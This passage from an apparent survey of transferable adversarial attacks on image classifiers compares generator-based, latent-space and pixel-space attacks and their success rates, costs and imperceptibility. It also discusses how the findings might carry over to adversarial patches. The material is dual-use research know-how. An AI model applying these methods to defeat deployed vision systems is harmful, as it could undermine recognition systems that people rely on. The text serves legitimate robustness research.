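$$L_{\text{cons}} = \sum_{\text{early blocks}} w\,\max\big(0,\; \tau - \cos(g, g')\big).$$

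It penalises the first generator only when the similarity falls below a threshold $\tau$. Each block has a learned weight $w$, and the ordinary attack loss on the surrogate stays the same.

Averaged over 21 target networks, the addition raised the success rate by 8.6 points for CDA and 8.5 for Nakka and Salzmann's generator. For the other four, it helped by 1.5 points or less. In a test with BIA, the choice of blocks affected the success rate, which was 42.6% without the addition, 44.0% with the extra loss on the early blocks, and 41.7% to 41.9% with it on the middle blocks, the late blocks or all six. These differences are small enough that repeated training runs would have been useful.

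After the addition, transfer improved considerably for Nakka and Salzmann's generator, even though variation in the overlap with the object rose from 2.59 to 2.98 points. Preserving the object's outline therefore can't be the whole reason for the gain. The teacher may also help by making training steadier, but it isn't enough alone, since using it without the early-block loss lowered BIA's success rate to 33.4%.

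### Searching latents for each image

The *Latent Transfer Attack* instead keeps the generating network fixed and uses an output loss. For each photograph, it adjusts the latents from Stable Diffusion's image encoder over 150 steps. At each step, it averages the loss over four random combinations of resizing and cropping, and every ten steps it smooths the change to the latents.

With ResNet50 as the surrogate, it fooled nine networks (including the surrogate) an average of 89.9% of the time, compared with 83.4% for P2FA. On the four transformers, it averaged 86.5%, almost 14 percentage points above the best competing method. On these figures alone, a latent search with an output loss seems to transfer better than a pixel search with a feature loss.

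However, the latent attack makes larger changes. Clipping the pixels would break their link to the latents, so the method only penalises changes above 16 levels. If every pixel changed by exactly 16 levels, the signal-to-noise ratio would be

$$20 \log_{10}\frac{255}{16} \approx 24.05 \text{ decibels}.$$

No image that respects the limit can fall below this value, but the latent attack averaged 22.26. P2FA averaged 26.92, which corresponds to roughly a third of the latent attack's mean squared change. The latent attack's success rate also stayed at about 90% as the nominal limit varied from 4 to 32 levels, so the penalty hardly constrained the attack.

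Some of the advantage may still come from the latents, which favour smooth changes that survive resizing and transfer more easily. The comparison doesn't separate this from the effect of a larger change. Testing both attacks at equal pixel change, for instance by allowing P2FA a higher limit, would help separate these effects. In a small study, eight people judged 19% of the latent attack's images to be originals, compared with 91.5% of untouched photographs, so its changes weren't very faint.

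### Computing costs

The *Latent Transfer Attack* paper gives running times on a Tesla V100 graphics card. The success rates are averages over the same nine networks, with ResNet50 as the surrogate.

| Attack | What it adjusts | Seconds per image | Success rate, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| GI-FGSM | Pixels | 0.53 | 52.2 |
| BFA | Pixels | 2.15 | 82.7 |
| P2FA | Pixels | 22.71 | 83.4 |
| Latent Transfer Attack | Latents | 38.14 | 89.9 |
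| DiffAttack | Diffusion latents | 68.42 | 51.1 |

GI-FGSM, which uses an output loss, is the fastest. BFA takes four times as long and succeeds far more often. P2FA takes about ten times as long as BFA but raises the success rate by less than one point. Transfer therefore depends more on the choice of features and weights than on the amount of computation.

A trained generator needs one forward pass per image, but neither Nakka and Salzmann nor the benchmark gives a training time. Wang and colleagues ask future papers to report how much computation their methods use. Generators are commonly trained for one pass through ImageNet's 1.2 million images, which takes about 1.2 million gradient computations through the surrogate. MI-FGSM uses ten per image, so it could attack 120,000 images with the same number. The latent attack uses 600 per image and would reach that total after 2,000 images.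 These counts leave out the computation needed to run the generator or decoder, but as in the break-even estimate for RFLA-Gen, whether training a generator saves computation depends mainly on how many outputs the attacker needs.

### Which conclusions could apply to patches?

The idea that output losses tend to exploit details of one network's final layers is the most likely to carry over to patches. It doesn't depend on the perturbation's size or shape, and it fits the UPA-RFAS results on models related to the surrogate. The targeted results should carry over for a similar reason, so someone who wants a patch to show what a network associates with "bullfrog" still needs a loss that involves that class.

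The preference for middle layers is less certain for patches. Early layers were a poor choice partly because disrupting them required large pixel changes, which a patch can make. The argument for the Intermediate Level Attack is also much weaker, because a patch's pixel changes can grow without breaking any limit. The best layer for a patch might be earlier than the best one for a faint perturbation, so a patch-maker would have to repeat the search over layers.

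A patch's small area creates a different difficulty. For an image 224 pixels on a side, the layer that Nakka and Salzmann chose in ResNet152 has a grid of 14×14, or 196 positions. A patch 50 pixels on a side covers about ten of them. If its effect stayed within those ten, each would have to change by

$$\sqrt{196/10} \approx 4.4$$

times as much as under a whole-image perturbation to produce the same squared distance. In practice, the effect spreads somewhat, which lowers the figure. A generator trained on this loss would still have a strong incentive to produce a few extremely long feature vectors, and defences such as norm clipping remove exactly those. A loss based on cosine similarity, like the contrastive one in UPA-RFAS, would avoid this.

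Jeong and colleagues' finding is the hardest to apply. Their generator takes the photograph as input and can fit its changes to the object in it. A generator of universal patches receives only random noise, sometimes with a class label, and its patch has to work beside any object and at any position, so it has no outline to preserve. The finding could apply more directly to a generator that designs a patch for one known scene. A variation might also help with fine-tuning methods like RFLA-Gen, where training can weaken the generator's ability to draw recognisable things. The teacher would be a frozen copy of the original generator, and the extra loss would keep the early blocks close to that copy while the later blocks learned to fool the target network.
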